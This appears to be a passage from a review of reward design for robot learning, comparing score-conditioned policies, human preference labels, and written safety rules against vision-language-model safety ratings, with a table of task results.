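The policy then learns to reproduce recorded actions, given the scores of the rollout they came from. When the robot runs, an engineer requests high scores on the desired qualities. The system therefore doesn't have to combine the scores into one reward, and the engineer can request different behaviour without retraining. In one simulated task, the recordings showed nuts placed quickly only on the left peg and slowly on both pegs, but the policy learned to place a nut quickly on the right peg.

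On four tasks with a real arm, the method outperformed the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 rollouts per method on each task. When setting a table, policies trained only on success put things in the right places but often dropped the plates. The 38-point average gain measures overall performance, so it does not show how much gentler the robot became. On a simulated rearrangement task, the method's advantage over using the same number of overall preferences was small (84% against 79%) and within the margin of error.

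People labelled individual qualities about 50% faster per label than overall preferences, because they could give several labels after watching a pair of videos once. For the task of moving toast to a plate, they made 1,477 comparisons from 295 pairs of videos.

### Written rules or learned scores

One advantage of training a policy against a written rule is that the reward doesn't depend on how a network scores a scene's appearance. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, measuring how far the drawer had actually opened avoided most of the wrong-object failures that learned rewards produced. An engineer can also read a rule and argue about its threshold. But an exact rule can still reward the wrong behaviour, as the flipped Lego brick showed.

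Tayal and Nambi used the same training method to compare a simple collision signal with graded safety ratings from a vision-language model (VLM). The VLM rated each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was. They calibrated its ratings using one label per rollout, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened.

| Task | Collision signal: success, cost | VLM ratings: success, cost |
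|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a cluttered room | 31%, 2.8 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Navigation in homes | 65%, 1.6 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Fetching in homes | 60%, 7.1 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Reaching past an obstacle | 25%, 1.2 | 45%, 3.5 |

Neither signal was better on every task. On the first and last tasks, the collision signal produced safer but less successful robots. Tayal and Nambi explain that the collision signal gives no warning before contact, so the gate intervened too early and kept the policy away from safe states. This weakness comes from the signal being all-or-nothing, not from the use of written rules. In a simple driving simulation, they also tested the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which is exact and graded. It gave 38% success and a cost of 1.1, slightly better than the VLM ratings at 32% and 1.3.

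A real robot usually needs a detector to estimate such distances, and the detector is often a learned network that makes mistakes. Force and joint sensors avoid this problem, but only for the quantities they measure.

The larger difficulty is writing rules for tasks nobody has planned for. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* notes that each task needs its own stages, thresholds and weights, and Liang and colleagues point out that this work grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. Tian and colleagues add that quality is often subjective or depends on small physical consequences, such as tearing part of a napkin while folding it. People comparing rollouts of the toast task used 41 labels. Because the robot sometimes picked up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, they raised hygiene, a concern that an engineer writing rules for force and collisions could easily overlook.

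Even a general rule may need exceptions. SafeVLA applies its rules throughout every task and acknowledges that they are not tied to the instruction. A rule against moving other objects makes sense when a robot fetches a cup but not when it clears a table. Limits on contact force or collisions with people transfer more easily between tasks, so they suit written rules better. Human comparisons are more practical for qualities like hygiene or neatness, but the model that learns from them needs the same tests as any other learned reward.
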